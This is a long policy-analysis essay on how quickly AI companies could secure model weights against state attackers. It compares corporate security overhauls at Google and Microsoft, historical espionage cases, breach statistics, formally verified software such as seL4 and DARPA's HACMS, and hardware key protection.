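Inaccurate device records caused some of the delay. If a repair moved a hard drive from one laptop to another, the inventory could merge the two laptops into a single record. Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. Older software also caused delay. Some design programs depended on shared network folders without adequate encryption, and many products from other companies couldn't present a certificate.

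The last few cases took the longest. At one stage, 90% of Google's corporate applications had migrated, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google’s Wholesale Move To Cloud and Take On Security*. The rest included work that Google could not simply stop, such as financial operations and physical security. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) recounts that management support declined after the first rollout succeeded and the remaining work was underfunded. Temporary exceptions lasted much longer than planned, and more people came to use them. Many teams left the old network only when the pandemic closed the offices, the only places where it existed. They moved to a VPN, which still trusted the network to some extent, and Google had not finished replacing that VPN in June 2023.

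It is hard to tell how well BeyondCorp has kept states out. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported from documents Edward Snowden had leaked that American and British intelligence had tapped the private links between Google's data centres. BeyondCorp governs how employees reach internal services, so it would not have protected those links even if Google had finished it by then. It also gives little protection against an employee with legitimate access, such as the Google engineer who later stole AI secrets.

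### Microsoft from the 2002 memo to the stolen key

Microsoft's first large effort began in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Microsoft then halted work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and searched their code for flaws. In 2004, it turned on the Windows firewall by default and made a set of security steps mandatory for most of its products.

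The programme focused mainly on the software Microsoft sold and did much less to protect the company's own accounts and networks, which later ran cloud services for governments and businesses. In 2020, the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign, which spread through a supplier's software update, read some of Microsoft's source code.

A more damaging intrusion followed in 2023. A Chinese state group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone signs in to an online service, the identity system issues a digital token signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature instead of asking for the password again, so anyone who holds the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

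The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. According to BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*, the company stopped replacing these keys by hand that year, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, but had not yet automated the process. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a second mistake let the hackers use it to forge tokens that also opened business accounts, according to Duo's *CSRB Microsoft should refocus on security after cloud intrusion*. They broke into 22 organisations and targeted hundreds of people, including the US Commerce Secretary (Claims Journal, 2024).

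The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government body that investigated major cyberattacks, concluded in an April 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Microsoft could not show the Board how the hackers had obtained the key. It had suggested that the key leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails, but The Record reported that Microsoft had no logs or other evidence of this.

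The Board also linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora and to the 2011 intrusion at RSA, which makes login security products. If the link is correct, the same group was still attacking identity systems at large technology companies 14 years after it broke into Google. Such an attacker can try again after a defender's three-year programme ends.

By the time the Board reported, another state had broken into Microsoft. In January 2024, the company disclosed that Russian hackers had been reading some senior executives' email since late November 2023. They had guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second form of identification. Microsoft had announced its new security programme only earlier that November, so the intrusion is little evidence of whether the programme worked. It does show that a company may have little time between deciding to rebuild and being attacked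 again.

### The Secure Future Initiative

In May 2024, a month after the Board's report, Microsoft widened its new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, to six areas, according to the company's account in BusinessWorld's *A commitment to a safer future for the Philippines*. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far on the programme at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 engineer-years. The most recent staffing figure, from the November edition, was the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers, or roughly 15% of Microsoft's workforce of about 228,000. Microsoft calls the programme the largest cybersecurity effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputed that, arguing that the earlier Trustworthy Computing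 programme had forced Microsoft to stop developing its main products and the new one had not.

Microsoft divided the work into 28 objectives. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) described five as nearing completion. By July 2026, 32 months after the launch, three had reached their target, three more were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). That leaves ten further behind if the total is still 28. The percentages in the July column below come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026).

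| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | 92% of employee accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Credentials confined to one environment | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Services that keep logs in the standard format | No figure given | More than 72% | No figure given |
| Programme to remove excessive access rights | No figure given | 78% complete | No figure given |
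| Objectives at target | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Microsoft chose these measures and reported its own results, and the definitions changed between reports. The sign-in figures, for example, cover different groups, so they show the direction of progress better than its size. They also measure how widely Microsoft has applied a control, not whether a state could get past it.

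Some of the work has slowed as it nears completion. The share of credentials that an intruder could use to cross from one environment into another fell from about 6% to 2% in seven months, but only to 1.3% in the next eight. Work on protecting sign-in has not slowed in this way, but if 0.03% of a million user and device pairs lacked protection, 300 would still be exposed, and the Russian hackers needed only one weak account to get in.

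### What three years bought

The three programmes started from different positions, so the durations below are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | Start | First results | Wide coverage | Next known state intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondCorp (Google) | 2011 | Several years for most of the basics | Over half of devices by mid-2017, within about 6 years | Tapped data-centre links, reported in October 2013 |
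| Trustworthy Computing (Microsoft) | January 2002 | Training and code review within months | Mandatory steps for most products in 2004, after about 2 years | 2020 at the latest |
| Secure Future Initiative (Microsoft) | November 2023 | Main signing keys in protected hardware by September 2024, after 10 months | Stronger sign-in for 92% of employee accounts by April 2025, after 17 months | Late November 2023, within a month |

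In less than three years, Microsoft made the most progress on identity, meaning how it establishes who is signing in and from what device. By September 2024, for example, it had moved its main signing keys into hardware security modules and automated their replacement. It then began moving the signing software into confidential computing. Microsoft says that by November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for its main business identity service. These steps address several of the weaknesses behind the 2023 theft.

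Microsoft also improved its logs and separated its systems more strictly. It now tracks more than 98% of its production infrastructure centrally and keeps security logs for two years. Better logs might have shown how Storm-0558 got the key, although they would not have stopped the theft. Microsoft also revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources and removed old accounts and applications, which should make it harder for an intruder in one part of the company to reach the rest.

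Neither company finished rebuilding within three years. Google had completed only part of the groundwork by 2014, and Microsoft was still short of its targets on most of its objectives in mid-2026. Microsoft was also still repairing about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in containers, the packages in which much cloud software runs. The number of distinct flaws is much smaller, because a single flaw can appear in many containers, but new ones evidently keep appearing.

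Much of the delay came from Google's choice to change its network without interrupting anyone's work, and an AI company could choose differently. At first, Google moved people only after showing that their applications would still run. It went faster once it automated the moves and made the new network the default, and closing its offices got some groups to move after years of persuasion had failed. A company that accepted broken tools and slower research for a few months could probably have done the same work sooner. But jbash, the former security practitioner quoted earlier, expected AI companies to refuse that kind of disruption. Google's own managers lost interest in BeyondCorp even though it made remote work easier.

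### Why an AI company might be faster or slower

The main reason to expect an AI company to rebuild faster is that it is smaller. Google and Microsoft had to change the habits of very large workforces, while a frontier AI company may have only a few thousand employees. If the work grows in proportion to staff, an AI company with 5,000 employees would need about 750 security engineers to match Microsoft's effort. A well-funded company could hire and train a team that large within three years. A company founded in the past decade or so has also had less time to accumulate unused systems that need to be removed. By April 2025, Microsoft had removed 6.3 million unused tenants, which are separate customer environments in its cloud, and it later removed 1.4 million unused applications.

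The methods are also better known now. Tishbi and colleagues wrote that BeyondCorp was uncharted territory when Google began it. An AI company can now buy much of the technology from Google and its competitors. It can also start with the few systems that hold model weights and leave most of the systems used for office work until later.

Microsoft's signing keys suggest how quickly a company can protect one small, valuable asset, but model weights are harder to protect. A key takes up a few kilobytes and is used for one simple operation, so it can stay inside a small device even while in use. Weights are far larger and have to work across many chips at once, and the similar device that RAND wanted for them did not exist in 2024. Ten months is therefore an optimistic benchmark for securing weights, and it does not apply to algorithmic insights.

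Constant change could slow an AI company's rebuild. While Google was moving its employees to a new network, those still on the old one could adopt new applications that depended on it. AI researchers try new tools and rearrange their systems all the time, so they would probably ask for exceptions more often than Google's employees did. A company that hires quickly also has to give new people access every week, and it could make a mistake each time.

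AI companies also depend on cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft. The 22 organisations that Storm-0558 broke into could not have replaced the stolen key, because it belonged to Microsoft. An AI company that stores its weights with a provider likewise relies on that provider's identity system, staff and repair schedule, so the provider's unfinished security work may leave the weights exposed even if the company's own offices are secure. The company can reduce this dependence by encrypting the weights with keys that only it controls, or by running its own data centre, but both take time.

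An AI company may also face a stronger attacker. Storm-0558 succeeded partly because Microsoft had left an old key in service and accepted it where it should not have worked. A top-priority state operation against an AI company could look for less obvious mistakes, recruit employees, or tamper with equipment before delivery. BeyondCorp and the Secure Future Initiative were mostly attempts to correct ordinary weaknesses across a whole company, which is closer to SL3 and parts of SL4 than to SL5.

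## State intrusions into isolated and classified systems

Google and Microsoft had to rebuild while their staff and customers stayed online. RAND's SL5 would instead keep model weights on an isolated network, with guards and vetted staff. Governments have protected their most valuable secrets in roughly this way since the 1940s, and other states have sometimes reached them anyway. Three of the five best-known cases involved isolated or classified sites, and the other two involved sensitive systems that stayed connected.

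### The air gap at Natanz

Iran enriched uranium in a guarded underground hall at Natanz, and the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. Malware now called Stuxnet still reached them. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet could cross the air gap on portable drives. The earliest infections that researchers traced were at Iranian engineering companies that probably supplied the plant, so people with legitimate access most likely carried it in.

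Stuxnet made centrifuges fail while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. An early version was in circulation by late 2007, but a security company in Belarus didn't identify the program until June 2010.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo contrasted such isolated sites with AI companies, which are essentially startups whose product is meant to be reachable from anywhere. They implied that a state that can get into a centrifuge plant can get into a startup. That is fair for sabotage and tampering, where the attacker only has to get something in. Stealing weights also requires getting terabytes out, which Stuxnet did not need to do. Natanz is therefore weaker evidence that a state could steal weights from an isolated site than that it could corrupt them there.

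### What insiders took

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, operated from remote, fenced sites. The army censored mail and told most of the more than 100,000 workers only what their own jobs required. Soviet intelligence got in through people who worked on the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been passing British secrets to the Soviets since 1941, arrived at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in 1944 and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the next year. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949, about eight years after he started spying. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, independently gave the Soviets similar information and never stood trial. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

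The Manhattan Project could not be selective about scarce talent during a war, and several agencies shared the work of catching spies. Most of the spies acted from political conviction, so checking for debts or unexplained money would not have found them. Los Alamos had also relaxed compartmentalization because its hardest problems required scientists from different groups to talk to each other. AI companies have the same shortage of talent and the same need for researchers to talk across teams. The spies took knowledge, which is more like algorithmic insights than model weights.

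The CIA's loss of its own hacking tools in 2016 is closer to a theft of weights. US senator Ron Wyden (2020) attached excerpts from the agency's internal investigation to a letter to the Director of National Intelligence. The investigators concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from a software development network. They could not be more precise because the network kept too few records. Its users shared administrator passwords, and it had no effective controls on removable media. The agency had nevertheless certified and accredited the network, which met all of its requirements at the time.

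The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The investigators wrote that if the employee had given the tools to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

The investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the tools, which were in a better-protected folder of several terabytes. Their reasons were the folder's protection, its size, which made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks' publication of older versions of tools when newer ones were in the folder. This is encouraging for the three-year view, since the two sets of files were on the same network and only the better-protected one seems to have stayed secure. But size alone does little to stop a patient insider. Prosecutors said that Harold Martin, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA),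 had taken home about 50 terabytes over some two decades before his arrest in 2016.

The NSA may have lost other tools by using them. *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis of Cyber-enabled Theft of the U.S. Intellectual Property* (2021) lists a report that hackers linked to Chinese intelligence had NSA tools in 2016, more than a year before those tools leaked publicly. Symantec, the security company which discovered this, thought the hackers might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. An AI model offered to the public has a similar weakness, because outsiders can train an imitation on its answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in early 2025.

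The intelligence agencies were also slow to fix known security problems. When Wyden wrote in June 2020, 32 months after the CIA's investigators had reported, the main American network for top-secret intelligence reportedly still did not require a second form of identification at sign-in. An inspector general had found 20 earlier security recommendations still open across the agencies. Despite having secrets to protect, vetted staff and a recent disaster, the agencies had not finished basic security work after nearly three years.

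### Sensitive systems that stayed online

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the files from background checks on people who needed security clearances, including their debts, illnesses and foreign contacts. Because the files were sensitive but unclassified, OPM kept them on ordinary connected systems. Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak* dates the first intrusion to July 2012. Federal News Network reported that the intrusions were discovered in March 2014 and April 2015, and that two different groups were probably responsible. The first intrusion went unnoticed for about 20 months. The intruders took 5.6 million fingerprints and files on 21.5 million people, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*.

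The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) attributed the theft to a foreign adversary. The committee called the breach a failure of "culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*, though Krebs on Security (2016) noted that the report also blamed outdated technology. The report came from the committee's Republican majority, which was investigating a Democratic administration, but its diagnosis is hard to dispute because OPM's inspector general had warned about poor security for years.

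The stolen OPM files can also help a state attack other organisations. A foreign intelligence service can use them to identify cleared employees with debts or relatives abroad and decide whom to approach. If an AI company hires people who once held clearances, the state that stole the files may already have records on them.

In late 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers had probably been inside for one to two years. They took call records of more than a million people, recorded some calls by senior political figures and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. American and allied agencies reported in August 2025 that the group had succeeded by exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that they had not seen it use any zero-days.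 *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis* also lists an earlier seven-year intrusion by Chinese hackers into ten mobile carriers operating in thirty countries.

States can also break in through a target's suppliers. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo described how the SolarWinds hackers put a backdoor into 18,000 organisations through one company's software updates. They then chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and went undetected for about 14 months.

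None of these victims had anything like the full set of SL5 measures. OPM and the carriers left known weaknesses unfixed, and the CIA's network lacked even the monitoring that the agency used elsewhere. The cases show that money, secrecy and official accreditation often fail to produce good security, but they cannot show that a site with every measure in place would also fail.

### The arithmetic of many routes

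An attacker needs one route to work, while the defender has to hold all of them. Suppose a company wants an 85% chance of keeping its weights for two years, the middle of the 80 to 90% range proposed on LessWrong. Suppose also that RAND's 38 attack vectors are 38 separate routes to the weights, and that they succeed or fail independently. If each route holds with probability p over the two years, all of them hold with probability p³⁸. The company therefore needs

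p³⁸ = 0.85, so p = 0.85^(1/38) ≈ 0.996.

The defense of each route can have at most about a 0.43% chance of failing, or 1 in 230. A company with a 99% chance of securing each route would have a 68% chance of securing them all.

| Independent routes | Each must hold with probability | Overall chance if each holds at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 95% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 90% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 82% |
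| 38 | 99.6% | 68% |

Nobody could confirm such a figure by testing. To be 95% confident that a route fails less than 0.43% of the time, a company would have to see it withstand about 700 realistic attempts without a failure, and nobody could stage a top-priority state operation that many times.

Real routes are not independent, however. A shared administrator password or a disloyal engineer can open several at once. If the failure of one route always meant the failure of all 38, each would need only an 85% chance of holding. Dependence cannot make the requirement much stricter than 99.6%, because the chance that at least one route fails is never more than the sum of the individual chances. A failure chance of 0.39% per route, which is 15% divided by 38, is therefore always low enough.

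The same dependence weakens successive barriers, such as services that share a flawed operating system, and states are well placed to exploit it. Lahav and Nevo pointed out that China requires anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. An attacker with a large enough stock of flaws may have one for every barrier.

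Most of the vectors that RAND listed get an attacker only part of the way to the weights. Suppose a site has 38 ways in, each with a 10% chance of working. An attacker who tries them all has a 98% chance of getting in. But if everything that leaves has to pass one checkpoint, and the checkpoint has an 85% chance of stopping a theft, the chance that the theft succeeds is 98% of 15%, or just under 15%. The site meets its target even though intruders will almost certainly get in. Hardware limits on how fast data can leave are based on this reasoning. A checkpoint doesn't help if the way in also gives the attacker control of it, and it doesn't prevent sabotage or stop people from leaving with insights in their heads.

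Any particular site will face only some of the 38 vectors. An American company operating in the United States has little reason to fear a foreign military takeover, and a site without remote access has no remote sign-in to attack. RAND also assumed only SL1 protection when it scored feasibility, so its scores do not apply to an SL5 site.

On the other hand, the list is incomplete, and RAND expected states to have methods that its experts had never heard of. Lahav and Nevo gave the example of the faint radio signals that computers give off, which reveal what they are processing. Governments had exploited these signals since the Second World War, but the public learned of the technique only when a researcher published it in 1985. A single vector on the list can also cover many ways in, since "vendors with access to information" may mean hundreds of companies.

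The calculation is useful for comparing strategies, even though 38 is not a count of anything an attacker would actually try and 99.6% is not a real engineering requirement. Reducing the number of independent routes from 38 to five raises the tolerable chance of failure on each from 0.4% to 3.2%. A company with three years to secure itself will usually gain more by removing routes than by perfecting the defence of every one.

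### What a list of breaches leaves out

In *America's Endangered AI*, Heiding and Inglis (2026) cited researchers at Harvard and Berkeley who had listed over 300 serious cases, between 1995 and 2024, of Chinese hackers spying or of Chinese theft of intellectual property. Heiding and Inglis wrote that the United States had failed to secure its assets in every one, and concluded that AI systems would need deliberate help from the government.

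The record shows that Chinese espionage has been persistent and often successful. But a catalogue of thefts includes only successful attempts, so estimating how often a state succeeds would also require the total number of attempts.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) comes closer to providing this. Its dataset may be related to the one behind the figure of 300, since both come from researchers at the same two universities and cover the same years, and Kao and Heiding (2025) appeared together at a security conference. It contains 164 attempts to steal American companies' secrets, 129 of them attributed to China. The attempts succeeded in 126 cases and failed in 38. In one failure, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar copied trade secrets to a portable drive, and the authorities arrested him before he could take them to a new employer in Shanghai.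 They would not have had time to stop a thief who sent the secrets over a network.

The 77% success rate in this dataset is no more reliable as a general figure. Kao and Tadepalli warn that it covers only cases that somebody detected and reported, which leaves out undiscovered thefts and attempts that a company blocked without telling anyone. Nobody knows how many of either are missing. If 100 attempts failed for each failure on the list, the success rate would be 126 out of 3,926, or about 3%. If there were also ten successful thefts for each known one, it would be about 25%.

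The FBI's caseload suggests that any public list of cases is a small sample. Its former director Christopher Wray, quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), said the bureau opened a new case against Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours. At that rate, it would open 164 cases in under three months, although many investigations don't concern company secrets or lead to a proven theft.

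The victims also differ greatly from an AI company trying to reach SL5. In one of Kao and Tadepalli's examples, a manager passed a sprinkler company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. Probably few companies in the dataset had prepared for a top-priority state operation or faced one. The dataset is better evidence about ordinary corporate security, which leaves many companies open to attacks that require far fewer resources.

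Such lists can still indicate which routes states use. CSIS, an American research institute, compiled a separate list of Chinese espionage cases, which it described as incomplete, and found that 46% involved hacking. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considered insiders the most damaging route.

Companies do not seem to become much more careful with their knowledge after some of it is stolen. Kao and Tadepalli estimated that revenue fell by about 40% within five years of a successful theft, and they found no such effect after a failed one. Yet the victims went on patenting with foreign colleagues, hiring Chinese graduates and operating in China much as before. The study did not measure spending on security, so the companies may have responded by increasing it.

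### Why nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons are the best counter-example. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and there is no publicly known case of anyone stealing a complete one. Governments can evidently guard some valuable objects for decades, even through the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The record is weaker for things that are easier to carry. In the early 1990s, thieves took small quantities of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from former Soviet sites. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch company, took designs for uranium centrifuges home to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, and the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed at Natanz were derived from those designs.

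Warheads are also easier to protect than model weights. A warhead is heavy and spends most of its life in storage, where few people need to touch it. A guard can see whether a warhead is still there, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. A company that serves a model to customers has to keep the weights loaded on many chips all day. It also replaces the model every few months, which means new files, new software and new reasons for people to have access.

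The strongest states have also had little reason to try to steal another country's warheads, because they have their own and an attempt could start a war. The warheads' safety is therefore weak evidence of how well their guards would do against a determined, top-priority operation. Stealing AI model weights costs far less and is easier to deny, and a state that is behind in AI would gain much more from it.

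A finished model that is encrypted and stored offline is reasonably similar to a warhead in a bunker, and the nuclear record gives some reason to think such a model can be kept safe. That record is much less reassuring about a model in daily use. Algorithmic insights resemble the bomb's design, which Soviet spies obtained before the first bomb exploded.

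## Small systems built to resist strong attackers, and a data centre designed on the same principles

A model in daily use can't be kept isolated, so the systems around it have to protect it. The best technical argument for the three-year view is that the critical part of these systems can be small. Nobody knows how to remove every flaw from tens of millions of lines of code, but researchers have come close with about ten thousand. Professional attackers have failed to take over vehicles that rely on such code. If an AI company could protect its model weights with so little code, the fifty-year security record of general-purpose software would matter much less.

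### A kernel small enough to prove

In 1972, the Air Force's panel asked for a mechanism that checks every access to data and is small enough to analyse completely. The modern software closest to that description is seL4, a microkernel from a research group in Australia. A microkernel is an operating system core that does little more than run programs, divide memory between them and pass messages. Device drivers, file storage and everything else run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel lets each program reach only what it has permission to use, so a flaw in one program need not endanger the others.

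In 2009, the group finished a proof that seL4's code behaves as its specification describes. Computer scientists call this formal verification. The proof covers every possible input and order of events, while testing covers only the inputs the testers tried. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The group described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, an executable design, and the C code that runs on the machine. They proved that the design allows everything the C code can do, and that the specification allows everything the design can do. The C code therefore never does anything the specification rules out. It can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or suffer a buffer overflow, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

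Much of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every operation. One is that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. The group proved more than 150 invariants, and most depend on others, so a change in one part of the kernel can invalidate the proof of another part.

Klein (2009) estimated that the whole proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years. Heiser (2009) estimated that the verification cost $6 million, against $87 million for certifying the same code under a conventional high-assurance scheme, based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line.

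Student projects and an early adaptation to other processors uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification then uncovered another 144. Many of these were simple slips, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in the more than 15 years since. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of code that the proof did not cover. This is the project's own record, but the code is public, so outsiders have had the chance to contradict it.

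It also took about thirty years to get from the first serious attempts to a complete proof of a practical kernel. In the late 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted a similar proof for a secure version of Unix. After five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and its simplifications had made the kernel about ten times slower. seL4, by contrast, runs at close to the speed of comparable kernels without a proof. This history fits the multi-decade view, but an AI company that starts now can use the result without repeating the work.

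### What the proof leaves open

A proof shows that code matches its specification, but the specification can also contain mistakes. Klein acknowledged this, but said that seL4's specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily. The group later reduced the risk by proving that, in some configurations, a system that follows the specification stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

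The proof also depends on conditions outside the verified code, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. Several matter for an AI company:

- The hardware has to work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. A top-priority state operation might tamper with it before delivery.
- About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be right, although the proof doesn't cover them.
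- Devices that write to memory without going through the main processor have to behave, or be absent. AI chips and fast network cards work in this way, and the software that controls them is far larger than seL4.
- The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing. One program can sometimes work out another's secrets from how long its operations take.

*The seL4 verification project* reports that Trustworthy Systems was still working on proofs about timing and multicore processors. Server processors have dozens of cores, so the verified version of seL4 is better suited to a small guard device than to the servers that run a model.

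Changing verified code also means repairing the proof. Klein recorded what this cost during the project:

| Change to the kernel | Work to build it | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new command that combines existing ones | One day | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts and fuller memory management | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| A new kind of temporary permission, under 5% of the code | No figure given | About 1 person-year |

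Small code changes can require a lot of new proof work. The temporary permission added little code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and verifying it took 17% as much effort as the original proof. Verification therefore suits components that rarely change, but AI companies change most of their software all the time.

### Attacks on a verified helicopter

A kernel is only one part of a working machine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to test whether verified parts could protect a whole vehicle. It had three 18-month phases and ended in 2017. Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability* put the planned cost at $60 million. The researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

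DARPA first gave a Red Team of professional penetration testers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the testers cut a flying quadcopter off from its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The testers broke into the helicopter in less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). They got in through configuration and memory flaws in components from other suppliers.

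The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, many of them in a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They didn't prove all of the software correct, but they did prove selected properties of the whole system, such as that it ignores any command without valid credentials. On the helicopter's mission computer, seL4 separated the critical software from the camera software, which still ran on ordinary Linux. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that hadn't been proved correct, because its only outside contact was through the mission computer.

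The first rebuilt quadcopter was ready after 16 months, and the Red Team then failed to break into it in six weeks of trying. DARPA later gave the testers full control of the helicopter partition that held the camera software, but they couldn't reach anything else from there. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board. In August 2021, DARPA let anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention try to take over the quadcopter, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that nobody succeeded.

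The Red Team concluded that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in use. This is better evidence than exists for most security products, because the attackers had the source code and tried several times. It also supports the view that three years is enough, since the first useful result took well under two.

The trials left out much of what a state could do. DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. It describes the testers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but that guarantee holds only if the hardware is correct. The designers also treated anyone with an operator's credentials as legitimate, so the system would not have stopped a disloyal operator or someone with a stolen password. The Red Team had six weeks at a time, whereas RAND's OC5 attacker has 1,000 people and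 several years. The Red Team was probably closer to OC2 or OC3 in staff and time, although the documents and the foothold saved it a lot of work.

In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher compared the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers rebuild the parts that matter most and wall off the rest. An AI company could do the same if the parts it has to rebuild are small enough.

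### What larger proofs would cost

RAND published a study in June 2026 on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how the effort grows with the amount of code. Klein's 6 person-years for 8,700 lines come to about 0.7 person-years per thousand lines. Applying that rate to larger systems gives the following:

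| System | Lines of code | Person-years of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 6 |
| A guard device between two networks (assumed size) | 50,000 | 34 |
| HACMS quadcopter, rebuilt parts | 80,000 | 55 |
| Linux kernel | About 40 million | 28,000 |
| A leading AI company, taking the low end of Nevo's "billions" | 1 billion | 690,000 |

The estimates for the larger systems are much too low, because the number of possible interactions between parts grows faster than the number of parts. The HACMS team did far less work than a full proof would have taken, but it proved much weaker properties.

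Even so, the Linux figure is slightly below the 31,000 engineer-years that Microsoft reported devoting to its Secure Future Initiative in 11 months. A rich company could pay for that much work, but it would struggle to find thousands of people who can write such proofs. Linux also has no complete specification to prove it against, and its developers would change the code long before anyone had finished. AI systems that write proofs might greatly reduce the labour, but someone would still have to decide what to prove.

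The guard device is a realistic project because a dozen specialists could supply 34 person-years of work in about three years, and a larger team might finish sooner. Within three years, a company can therefore hope to verify the components that separate its systems from one another, but not the systems themselves.

### How organisations guard their most important keys

Cryptographic keys are the most familiar example of a valuable secret protected by a small system. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a digital certificate that identifies the site. All of the authority's signatures depend on its root key. Anyone who copied that key could impersonate almost any website until browser makers stopped trusting the authority.

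The authority creates the root key inside a hardware security module and never lets it leave in readable form. The module accepts a document, signs it and returns the signature. If its sensors detect someone trying to open it, it erases its secrets. The authority uses the root key only to sign a few lesser keys, which do the daily work, so the device holding the root key can stay switched off and locked in a safe most of the time. Several people have to be present to use the root key. ICANN, which runs the internet's naming system, uses its own root key in ceremonies about four times a year, and at least three of seven appointed keyholders have to take part.

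The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar used such modules and still failed. In the summer of 2011, an intruder issued more than 500 false certificates in its name, including one for Google. Someone then used that certificate to spy on internet users, most of them in Iran. As far as investigators could tell, the intruder never extracted a key. The intruder only needed to control the servers allowed to request signatures, because DigiNotar had apparently left some of its modules active. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

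The modules can also have flaws. In 2019, two researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, showed that an attacker on the network could take over one manufacturer's module and copy every secret in it. The manufacturer repaired the flaws, but customers had bought the module to keep those secrets from being copied.

### Brundage's argument about weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued that AI companies could protect weights in much the same way. He used "security doomer" half-jokingly for anyone who thinks that states will steal AI systems whatever companies do, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

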